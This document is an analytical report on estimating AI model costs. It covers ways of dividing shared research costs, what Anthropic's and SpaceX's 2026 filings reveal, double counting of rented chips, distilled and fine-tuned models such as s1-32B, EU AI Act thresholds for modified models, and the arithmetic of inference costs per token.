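| Heron | $24 million | $144 million | $84 million | $24 million |
| Kestrel | $12 million | $72 million | $52 million | $12 million |
| Total | $40 million | $240 million | $240 million | $240 million |

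Wren's cost ranges from $24 million to $204 million and Heron's from $24 million to $144 million, although the developer spent the same amount in every case. Heron costs six times as much as Wren under the first rule and about an eighth as much under the last.

Dividing research costs among models by the computation in their final runs is the easiest method for outsiders, because they can estimate that computation for open-weight models and sometimes for API-based ones. However, this method penalizes larger models. Research that makes training more efficient also reduces the computation in a model's final run, so the model that benefits most from the research may be assigned the smallest share of its cost.

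Dividing research costs among models by revenue suits an investor who wants to know whether each product pays for its share of the research. But nobody knows the shares on the day of release, and they change as customers move to newer models. The rule can also make a model look cheaper to develop only because its weights were released. If the developer published Heron's weights and lost all of Heron's revenue to other hosts, Heron's cost would fall from $84 million to $24 million, and Wren's would rise from $104 million to $147 million.

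Charging all the shared costs to the first model helps the developer decide whether to make the second. Once Wren exists, making Heron costs only another $24 million, which the developer should weigh against Heron's expected sales. But $24 million is a poor measure of what it took to create Heron, and it depends on the order of release. If Heron had come out first, it would have cost $224 million and Wren only $4 million. DeepSeek-R1 is a real example of a cheap second model. Its reported 147,000 chip-hours cost about $294,000 at $2 an hour, because DeepSeek had already paid for V3 and the research behind it.

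Economists avoid choosing a rule for dividing shared costs by giving two limits. A model's incremental cost is what the developer would have saved by not making it, and its stand-alone cost is what the developer would have spent to make only that model. If Heron needed all the research, these are $24 million and $224 million. Any fair division has to fall between them, but the limits are too far apart to settle what Heron cost. The total for the whole family, $240 million, doesn't depend on how the shared costs are divided.

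Even a total for a model family or a company needs a cutoff date, since some of this year's research will go into next year's models. Denain and Wu's one-quarter delay is a sharing rule that assigns each year's research to the models released in the 12 months starting three months after that year begins, and to no others. For a company whose research spending doubles every year, moving the spending period one quarter later raises the total by 19%. A ratio of 12.3% would fall to 10.3%, with the same models and the same final runs.

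## Reading the accounts of AI companies

When outsiders cannot inspect a model, the developer's accounts are often the best evidence of what it cost. Accountants group spending by purpose and period, not by model, so an analyst who starts from a company's total spending has to know what each line includes before subtracting anything from the total.

### What the lines mean

| Accounting term | What it covers | Main contents at Anthropic |
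|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | Delivering what customers paid for | Running Claude for paying customers |
| Research and development | Creating new products | Computing for training, experiments and employees' own use of Claude, plus researchers' pay |
| Sales and marketing | Winning and keeping customers | Advertising, and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude |
| Capital expenditure | Buying equipment and buildings that last for years | Little of the computing so far, because Anthropic mostly rents it |
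| Purchase commitments | Promises to pay for future goods or services | Contracts for chips and data-centre capacity |

The first three are expenses, which reduce profit in the period when the company uses the goods or services. Capital expenditure becomes an expense gradually through depreciation, a yearly charge for the wear and ageing of equipment. A purchase commitment becomes an expense only when the supplier delivers. The same dollar can therefore appear as a commitment in 2026 and as cost of revenue in 2028, so adding the two figures counts it twice.

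Net loss is a poor guide to what AI costs. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). But $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash charge, mainly on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and under accounting rules Anthropic must record the increase as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $1.3 billion.

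### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic changed its figures as it prepared to sell shares, so it matters which version of the filing an analyst uses. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, included accounts up to the end of June. It left the third-quarter revenue and the table of contractual obligations blank, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). An amendment on November 2 filled in both, and another on November 10 raised the total commitments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17, two days before the shares began trading. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

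The best breakdown of the computing bill covers the first half of 2026. Anthropic published the total and the cost of revenue, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the rest.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
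| Free use of Claude | At most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware, by subtraction |

The last row is the total minus the two rows above it. It is a minimum because free use may have cost less than $0.64 billion, and because cost of revenue can include things other than computing, such as customer support, in which case subtracting all of it removes too much. On these figures, at least 66% of the computing went on training, research and internal use.

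Other numbers from the filing suggest that free use did cost less. Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs were $3.17 billion, and that fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude accounted for $2.7 billion of the increase over a year earlier. That leaves at most about $0.5 billion for everything else in that category. If Anthropic records all free use there, which press coverage of the filing implies but does not state, the minimum for training, research and internal use rises to about $6.1 billion, and the share rises only from 66% to 68%.

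The $5.93 billion covers more than making models. It also includes the computing that Anthropic's employees use when they work with Claude, which wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

The $5.93 billion also excludes staff costs. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion in the half-year, so its operating costs were about $16.98 billion. Subtracting cost of revenue and sales and marketing leaves $11.4 billion for research, development and general administration. At least $5.9 billion of that was computing, so up to $5.5 billion went on pay, share awards, data, offices and other costs. Epoch AI earlier used press reports to break down AI companies' spending, but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest.

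### Short-term computing and long-term commitments

Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Not all of the increase came from building models. Computing cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue. In the second quarter it cost 48% of revenue, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), which implies about $5.5 billion. Computing therefore accounts for about $4.4 billion of the $6.9 billion increase. Much of the rest came from $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations.

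About half of the quarter's computing bill was for capacity Anthropic rented at short notice. The amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), puts the bill for this capacity at $5.0 billion and says the capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts.

The $5.0 billion covers short-term contracts, whatever the chips were used for. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has already arranged, and any of its chips may serve customers, train models or run experiments. The premium for short-term capacity also makes spending a poor measure of computation. If short-term capacity cost 50% more than long-term capacity (an invented figure), $5.0 billion would buy only as many chip-hours as $3.3 billion would under long-term contracts. An analyst who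 divided the whole bill by the long-term price would then overestimate the quarter's chip-hours by about a fifth.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger. The November 10 amendment puts purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is almost 23 years of spending at the third quarter's rate. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Mint reports that about half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and payments continue as late as 2045. The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that set no fixed amount.

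These are not training costs either, because the money will pay for serving customers as well as research, and much of it will pay for models that nobody has designed yet. Some of it may never be spent. About 80% of the $518 billion in an earlier confidential version either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). But Anthropic can leave its agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027.

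Commitments help with forecasting. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is nearly 80% more than Anthropic would spend in a year at the third quarter's rate, so its computing bill will probably keep rising unless it cancels contracts. The figure doesn't indicate how much of the increase will go to training.

### SpaceX's AI segment

The rocket and satellite company SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. xAI had already merged with the social network X. SpaceX reports these businesses as one segment, which Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026) describes as Grok, X and computing infrastructure. The segment accounted for 61% of the group's capital spending in 2025. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026) gives the group total as $20.74 billion, so the segment's share was about $12.7 billion.

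The segment's $12.7 billion of capital spending in 2025 is not the cost of developing Grok, because any one training run uses up only a small part of the equipment's value. Epoch AI's estimate of $500 million for Grok 4's final run, for example, is about 4% of that spending. Some of the equipment SpaceX bought will train Grok's successors, and some now runs other companies' models.

The segment's operating results are also hard to use, because they include X. According to Social Media Today's *SpaceX filing provides insight into X, Grok and xAI* (2026), the AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, which implies costs of about $9.6 billion. Advertising on X brought in $1.8 billion, more than half of the revenue. The $9.6 billion also includes the costs of running X, and subtracting X's advertising sales would not remove them, because sales don't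 measure costs.

By the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX had renamed the segment "Super Intelligence", and the segment's revenue had risen to $7.56 billion from $2.56 billion in the previous quarter, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that most of SpaceX's AI revenue now comes from renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI, and compares the business to a cloud provider's. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) puts the segment's capital spending at $16.4 billion for the quarter, more than in the whole of 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that equipment is for Grok and how much is for tenants.

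### The same chips in two sets of accounts

Renting also makes it easy to count chips twice. Suppose a data-centre owner buys chips for $4 billion, expects them to last four years, and rents all of them to Heron's developer for $1.5 billion a year. Power, staff and repairs cost the owner another $0.2 billion a year.

| | First year | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's capital expenditure | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
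| Owner's running costs | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Developer's rent | $1.5 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Sum of all three | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion |

Both companies' accounts are correct, but adding the developer's rent to the owner's capital expenditure counts the chips twice, because the rent repays the owner for them. The rent also covers the running costs and a profit of $1.2 billion over the four years. The rent alone measures what computing cost the developer, and the owner's capital expenditure alone measures how much the industry has invested in chips.

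Adding Anthropic's spending to SpaceX's may count some computing twice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and SpaceX's AI segment spent $16.4 billion on equipment, for a total of $26.3 billion. One customer, which SpaceX calls Customer B, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.58 billion revenue that quarter, or about $5.0 billion. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. If so, the $5.0 billion would be half of Anthropic's computing bill and two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue.

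Even after subtracting $5.0 billion, the $26.3 billion total would still mix three months' rent with the purchase price of equipment that lasts for years. Anthropic's rent was also for chips that SpaceX had already installed, while much of the $16.4 billion probably paid for chips that will come into use later.

The $5.0 billion is also the amount Anthropic reported for short-term computing. The figures would match if SpaceX supplied most of Anthropic's short-term capacity, which the cancellation terms make plausible. The match could also be a coincidence, since both figures are rounded and Anthropic has other suppliers. The overlap will grow in any case, because Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026.

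Chips, like dollars, can be counted twice. SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres, and Anthropic uses capacity in both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, so a list of each company's chips could include the same machines under both. Epoch AI avoids this by keeping separate counts of who owns AI chips and who uses them, and notes in its documentation that some developers mainly rent. Sharing a data centre also makes its total capacity a looser upper limit on training runs. For Grok models trained since May 2026, the capacity of Colossus is too high a limit unless the analyst first subtracts the chips that run Claude.

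When a separate financing company buys the chips that Anthropic rents, the purchase belongs in the financing company's accounts and the rent in Anthropic's, while the chipmaker records a sale. The first such deal, called Big Sky, raised $35 billion, according to Hindustan Times.

Adding investments in AI companies to those companies' computing bills can also count the same money twice. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, so money that Google invests may return to it as payment for computing.

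### OpenAI, through press reports

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders still depend on press reports and the company's announcements. Anthropic's filing can be used to test how reliable such evidence is, because Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs from press reports before the actual figures came out.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's computing costs from articles in The Information, a technology news site. The site reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training and kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI counted the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as computing used for serving, which brought its total to $6.8 billion. Anthropic later reported $7.33 billion of computing and infrastructure costs, so the estimate was about 7% too low.

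Epoch AI's estimate of total spending was less accurate. It was $9.7 billion, while Anthropic reported $12.65 billion of operating expenses, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Business Standard, 2026). Some of the gap may come from definitions, because Epoch AI started from a loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, and companies that report such figures often also leave out share awards.

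Press reports about OpenAI's revenue have been less accurate. In September 2026, many news organizations reported that its annualized revenue was $70 billion. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the true figure was about $50 billion. Its sources said the higher number had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although OpenAI describes itself as growing rapidly.

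Both ways of counting are legitimate. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20. A developer that counts the full sale reports $100 of revenue and a $20 selling expense, while one that counts only what it receives reports $80 of revenue and no selling expense. Profit and computing costs are the same either way.

How a company counts partner sales affects its ratio of computing costs to revenue. Anthropic's computing cost 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If it had subtracted $2.7 billion of partner fees from its revenue, the share would have been 66%. Applying the 55% to OpenAI would give a computing bill of $38.5 billion a year from the September revenue figure and $27.5 billion from the corrected one. The $11 billion difference would come entirely from how partner sales are counted. These estimates are only illustrative, since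 the two companies may not have similar costs.

Reports of OpenAI's losses give a rough total for its costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That implies adjusted costs of about $21 billion, against $14.5 billion for Anthropic on its own adjusted basis. The two companies may adjust for different things, and there is no published breakdown of OpenAI's costs between serving and research.

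Estimates of a company's computing capacity provide a partial check on its reported spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at that date at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which would cost roughly $30 billion for a full year at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI's reported plan to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026 is believable because its capacity has been growing quickly.

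### From a company's total to one model

Accounts are most useful for setting limits. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on computing in 2024, $7.33 billion in 2025 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The computing for all the Claude models of those years therefore cannot have cost more than the total, about $28.5 billion. This limit also covers unreleased models such as Anthropic's "Model 2".

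Within that total, the division between research and serving depends on a rule that Anthropic has not published. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose that out of every 100 chip-hours Heron's developer pays for, 30 go to customers, 50 go to research, and 20 are idle because the developer keeps spare chips for busy periods. Serving takes 50% of the bill if the developer counts the idle hours as serving, 37.5% if it divides them in proportion to use, and 30% if it counts them as research.

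Anthropic says customer demand exceeds its supply, so it probably has few idle chips. It still has to divide the cost of networks, storage and chips that switch between tasks among different uses, and it pays for capacity when suppliers make it available, whatever customer demand is at the time. A small change in how it divides costs can have a large effect on the smaller categories. Moving a tenth of the first half's computing from research to serving would raise the cost of revenue by 38% and leave the total unchanged. Research would still take most of the computing, with its share falling from 66% to 56%.

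The accounts allow only a rough estimate of what a single model cost. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, on November 9, 2026. If a model's costs fall mainly in the quarter before its release, as Denain and Wu assumed for whole companies, the figure to use is the third quarter's $9.9 billion. Research took two-thirds in the first half of the year, and the same share of $9.9 billion is about $6.6 billion. If final runs took the same 10% to 23% of research computing that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, Anthropic's would have cost between $0.7 billion and $1.5 billion.

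That range covers every final run Anthropic paid for in the quarter. The company released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in September and may have been training models it has not announced. Fable 5.2 could be an earlier base model with more post-training, so its final run may have been cheap. Based on the accounts alone, Fable 5.2's final run could have cost anything from a few million dollars to more than a billion.

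## Models built on other developers' models

A company's accounts include only its own spending, so they miss any part of a model that someone else paid for. A developer can download another developer's open-weight model and train it further, or train its own model on answers from someone else's, usually collected through an API. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and many developers distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. When the starting model belongs to someone else, the new one can look very cheap because its reported cost leaves out the cost of developing the original.

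### A reasoning model for $14

In early 2025 several university groups released reasoning models that seemed to cost almost nothing. Sky-T1, from the University of California, Berkeley, became known for a training cost of less than $450. Another, s1-32B, cost even less. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. That comes to about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review of the field, puts the cost at a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices.

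The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. They sent each question to Google's Gemini through its API and recorded the reasoning and the answer. Then they removed every question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or a smaller Qwen model could already solve, using Anthropic's Claude to grade the attempts. From the rest they chose 1,000 examples across many subjects, favouring those with long reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them.

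The training nearly doubled the number of problems solved on a 2024 American mathematics competition, from 8 of 30 for the Qwen model to 15 for s1-32B. s1-32B solved 17 when the researchers stopped it from finishing early and added the word "Wait" to make it continue reasoning. But Qwen already had much of the ability that s1-32B showed on other tests. The score rose from 84% to 93% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 49% to about 60% on difficult science questions.

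The $14 also leaves out some of the researchers' own work. They trained a comparison model on all 59,000 examples, and it did not do much better. If that run used the same settings, it took about 59 times as long and cost about $800. The price of the Gemini answers is not public, but if the answers averaged 5,000 tokens at $1 per million, they cost about $300. On these assumptions, the comparison run and the data cost about 80 times as much as the final run, though the total would still be only about $1,100, excluding salaries.

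### Adding back the base model

The largest missing cost is Alibaba's pre-training of the Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba says used up to 18 trillion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version uses all its parameters for every token, so pre-training it took up to 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly more than the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

Denain and Wu's ranges for utilization and chip prices imply that pre-training the Qwen model cost between $4 million and $19 million. At 23% utilization and $2 an hour, the estimate is about $8.5 million, roughly 600,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning. This estimate excludes Alibaba's experiments and the post-training that turned the base model into the "Instruct" version.

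Sky-T1 started from the same Qwen model, so a combined total for the two should include the $8.5 million only once.

### A commercial product built on open weights

The added training can be a substantial share of the total. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a tool for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement did not name the base model, which the company later confirmed was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the computation used to train the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

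If that is right, an estimate of Cursor's own spending on the final run would leave out a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2, whereas the same approach leaves out nearly all of the computation behind s1-32B. Outsiders cannot check the ratio, because customers can use Composer 2 only through Cursor. When a product is offered through an API, outsiders may not even know that it uses another developer's model. In Cursor's case, they could then wrongly count pre-training that Moonshot paid for as Cursor's own spending.

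### Learning from a model behind an API

A developer that distills another model through an API still has to train its own model, because it does not get the other model's parameters. It can, however, skip some of the work of finding good training examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that competitors can acquire abilities this way at "a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently, but does not estimate the fraction.

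According to that post, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, which focused on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic says it identified MiniMax from technical details of the requests and checked their timing against MiniMax's public product plans. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

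*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked MiniMax for comment, but the story includes no reply. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to later US accusations against Moonshot. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The evidence against MiniMax therefore comes from Anthropic, a competitor that cited the case as a reason for keeping US export controls on chips. Its technical evidence may be sound, but outsiders cannot examine it.

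Buying 13 million answers at an average of 5 to 50 cents each would have cost MiniMax $650,000 to $6.5 million, or about 0.5% to 5% of the $141 million it spent on research computing in the year to September 2025. The answers could have saved much more than they cost if they replaced months of experiments, but nobody has published an estimate of the saving.

Denain and Wu tentatively suggest that distillation could help explain MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs, but the distillation may have happened too late. Anthropic's post does not give a start date for the campaign, and if it began in early 2026, it could not have affected a ratio based on spending up to September 2025.

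In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). If this is true, a developer that builds on the newest Qwen models may also be benefiting indirectly from Anthropic's spending.

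### What the 5% to 7% estimate covers

In its stock-market filing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, but this sum does not measure the size of the distillation business.

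This group includes more than distillers. Mint says it is likely to include AI laboratories that train on Claude's answers. But Sostav, a Russian trade publication, reports in *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* that the violations also include reselling access without permission and using Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, such as Russia. Anthropic also bars companies that are more than 50% owned from such countries, wherever they operate, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. An office worker at a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could therefore break the rules by using Claude to write emails.

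The filing does not separate distillers from the rest, and the November amendment added nothing on this point, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Distillers' payments could also exceed the 5% to 7%, because that estimate covers only the violations Anthropic has found. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the estimate may change as monitoring improves.

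Distillers record whatever they paid Anthropic as a cost of data or computing, and Anthropic records it as revenue. Anthropic's cost of revenue includes the chips that produced the answers, even though another company used those answers in its research.

### Three ways to attribute the cost

An analyst can count only what the new developer added, count everything in the model's lineage, or estimate what it would cost to repeat the work without the other developers' models. For s1-32B, the results differ by a factor of several million.

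| Rule | What it includes for s1-32B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Added spending only | The fine-tuning run | $14 |
| Added spending, with research | The fine-tuning run, the Gemini answers and one large comparison run | About $1,100 |
| Whole lineage | All of the above and Qwen's pre-training | About $8.5 million ($4 million to $19 million) |
| Repeating the work, method known | Pre-training a similar model and teaching it to reason without Gemini | About $9 million |
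| Repeating the work, method unknown | The same, with a typical amount of research | $38 million to $88 million |

The last two rows use DeepSeek-R1's $0.3 million as a stand-in for the cost of teaching a model to reason without another company's answers. The bottom row is the least certain because it assumes that the final runs would be 10% to 23% of research computing, the range Denain and Wu found for whole companies.

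Added spending is the right figure for a start-up or university that wants to make a similar model today. Qwen's weights are free to download, so such a group does not need to spend $8.5 million. But the figure holds only while other companies keep publishing strong models and selling access to them.

A total for the whole lineage is useful to someone who wants to know how much computing a model's abilities depend on. A regulator might use it because s1-32B's performance depends far more on Qwen's pre-training than on 26 minutes of fine-tuning. This total is hard to define for a model distilled through an API. Google trained Gemini for many purposes, so it would be unreasonable to assign its whole training cost to 1,000 examples. The table therefore counts only an assumed price for Gemini's answers. The same problem arises with MiniMax and Claude.

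The cost of repeating the work matters to a government that worries about losing access to foreign models, and to a company deciding whether withholding its own model would slow competitors down. It also gives the best idea of how much the new developer saved. Its weakness is that the new developer never repeated the work, so the analyst has to guess how many experiments a developer without help would need.

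Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a compromise for regulation that would count everything a developer spends to produce a model, including training its own teacher models and paying for answers from other companies' models. They would exclude free, openly available resources, partly because records of how they were made are often poor and partly because anyone can already use them. Under this rule, s1-32B would cost about $1,100, and Qwen's pre-training would not count.

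To keep a developer from publishing a half-finished model just to remove its cost from the count, the proposal would let regulators include the cost of anything the same developer had released within, for example, the previous six months. If Alibaba had made s1-32B itself soon after releasing the Qwen model, regulators could have counted the cost of pre-training Qwen.

Casper and colleagues use the term "distillation loophole" for leaving out a teacher model's training. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, but they name its teacher as DeepSeek-R1, which came after V3. The teacher was R1 Lite.

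### When the EU treats a modified model as new

EU law has to answer a similar question, because the AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

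Some companies will not know how much computation the original model took and will be unable to estimate it. According to the law firm Freshfields, they should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists both figures without limiting them to such companies, which makes them look like the general rule.

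The fine-tuning of s1-32B falls far below the threshold. Even at full speed, 7 chip-hours on H100s provide only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while a third of the estimate for the Qwen model is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 45,000 times as much. Composer 2 would be well above the threshold if Robinson's ratio refers to computation as the Commission counts it, because Cursor's training would then be three times as large as the base model's, or nine times the threshold.

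A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own training, summarize the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the obligations for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. This spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but computation is a weak indicator of how much a modification changes a model. The fine-tuning that produced s1-32B used a tiny fraction of the original model's computation, yet nearly doubled its score on the mathematics competition. The "significant change" test could in principle cover such a case, but the FAQ mentions only the one-third threshold.

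The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that when a developer keeps training a model from its own large pre-training run, the result counts as the same model, however much computation the developer adds. If Moonshot had done the same training as Cursor, the Commission would have treated the result as a further stage of Kimi K2.5.

A company that distils a model through an API has not modified that model, so the one-third rule does not seem to cover it. The guidelines' rule for synthetic data applies instead, and it counts the computation used to generate the answers but not to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues, working from a draft of the guidelines, wrote that the Commission counted teacher models too. The company also cannot measure how much computation its questions used on someone else's chips. Casper and colleagues suggest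 estimating this from the market price of computing, and setting a separate threshold in dollars, since the developer knows what it paid.

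## Estimating what it costs to serve a model

A company that buys answers through another developer's API knows what it paid for them but not what they cost to produce. An analyst can estimate that cost from the hourly price of a server and the number of tokens it produces:

Cost per million tokens = server price per hour ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Suppose a server with eight chips costs $16 an hour and produces 20,000 tokens a second. That is 72 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.22. If the server is busy only half the time, the hourly price stays the same and the cost per million doubles to $0.44. Companies that host open-weight models do the same calculation. Umans' *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* gives the example of a chip that rents for $4 an hour. Its tokens cost $1.11 per million if it produces 1,000 a second, and $0.11 if it produces 10,000.

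### Measuring an open-weight model

Server prices are fairly easy to find, so most of the work is in measuring how many tokens a server handles. Anyone with enough chips can measure this for an open-weight model. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX that times open-weight models on many kinds of chip. The models include Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. SemiAnalysis's *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per Nvidia B300 chip in August 2026, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. One chip therefore handles 21.9 million tokens an hour. SemiAnalysis estimates that the chip costs a large cloud company that owns it $2.26 an hour, which works out to $0.10 per million tokens. At the retail rent of $3.00 an hour, a million tokens cost $0.14.

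These figures count both the tokens the model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). The test replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, and sends the model the whole history at each step. The median request in the recordings has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*.

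At $0.10 per million tokens, that request costs about 1.5 cents. Charging the whole 1.5 cents to the 444 tokens the model wrote gives about $33 per million. Both figures describe the same work on the same chip, but they differ by a factor of 320, so a cost per million tokens is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it counts.

### What moves the result

The speed at which each user receives tokens has a large effect on cost because of batching, which means processing many requests at once. To write a token, a chip must load the model's active parameters from memory. For Z.ai's GLM-5, that is about 21 gigabytes per token when the server handles one request at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. In a large batch, many requests share each load, so the chip produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next one. Kimi K3 on the B300, at $2.26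 per chip-hour, is an example of this trade-off.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | $0.08 |
| 50 | 6,083 | $0.10 |
| 100 | 4,051 | $0.15 |
| 200 | 2,027 | $0.31 |

Reading a prompt costs less per token than writing a response, because a server can process the whole prompt in parallel but has to write the response one token at a time. Running V3 and R1 on servers with eight H800 chips each, DeepSeek recorded average speeds per server of 73,700 tokens a second for reading and 14,800 for writing. At $16 an hour per server, that works out to $0.06 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written.

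Caching further lowers the cost of reading repeated text. After reading a text, the server can keep the results of its calculations and reuse them when the next request starts with the same text. Memory limits how much it can keep. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on agent traffic and found that a system of B300 chips kept the results for 91% of the repeated text in the chips' own memory while serving 384 agents. The older B200, which has two-thirds as much memory, kept the results for 73% while serving about half as many agents, and fetched most of the rest from slower memory.

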